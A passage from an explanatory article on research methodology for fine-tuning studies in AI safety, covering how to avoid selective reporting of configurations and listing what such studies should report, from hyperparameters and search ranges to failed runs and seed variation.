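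The simplest way to correct for choosing a configuration by its results is to rerun it with new seeds and score it on prompts that weren't used to select it. If the study claims only that an effect can occur, searching for a configuration that produces it is legitimate, as long as the effect also appears in the rerun. If the claim is about the average case, choosing settings after seeing the results is harder to correct for, because the sample then reflects the researchers' preferences rather than a wider range of settings.

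Krishnamachari advises researchers to commit to the conditions and the main measure before seeing any results, then report every condition, including those in which the method fails. Committing to a single configuration would prevent selective reporting, but it would leave the other reasonable choices unexplored. Bell and colleagues therefore suggest registering a range of configurations in advance. Researchers must still use judgement to choose the range, but readers can see and dispute that choice more easily than an unexplained learning rate.

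### What to report

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. While 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, only 10% gave the number of configurations tried and 8% the ranges searched. A fine-tuning study in AI safety should report:

- **The claim:** whether the behaviour can occur, usually occurs or can't occur within a stated budget.
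- **The full configuration:** every hyperparameter, including $\alpha$ and the scaling rule for LoRA, together with the loss mask and the software version.
- **The source of the settings:** a library default, a published guide, a search or an earlier paper.
- **The search:** the range for each setting, the number of tries, the method of choosing them and the computing time, for the baseline as well as the new method.
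- **Every result:** harm and task performance for each run, including failed runs.
- **The variation:** the spread between seeds and the spread between configurations, as separate figures.
- **The timing:** which choices the researchers made before seeing results, and whether the main finding held up in new runs.
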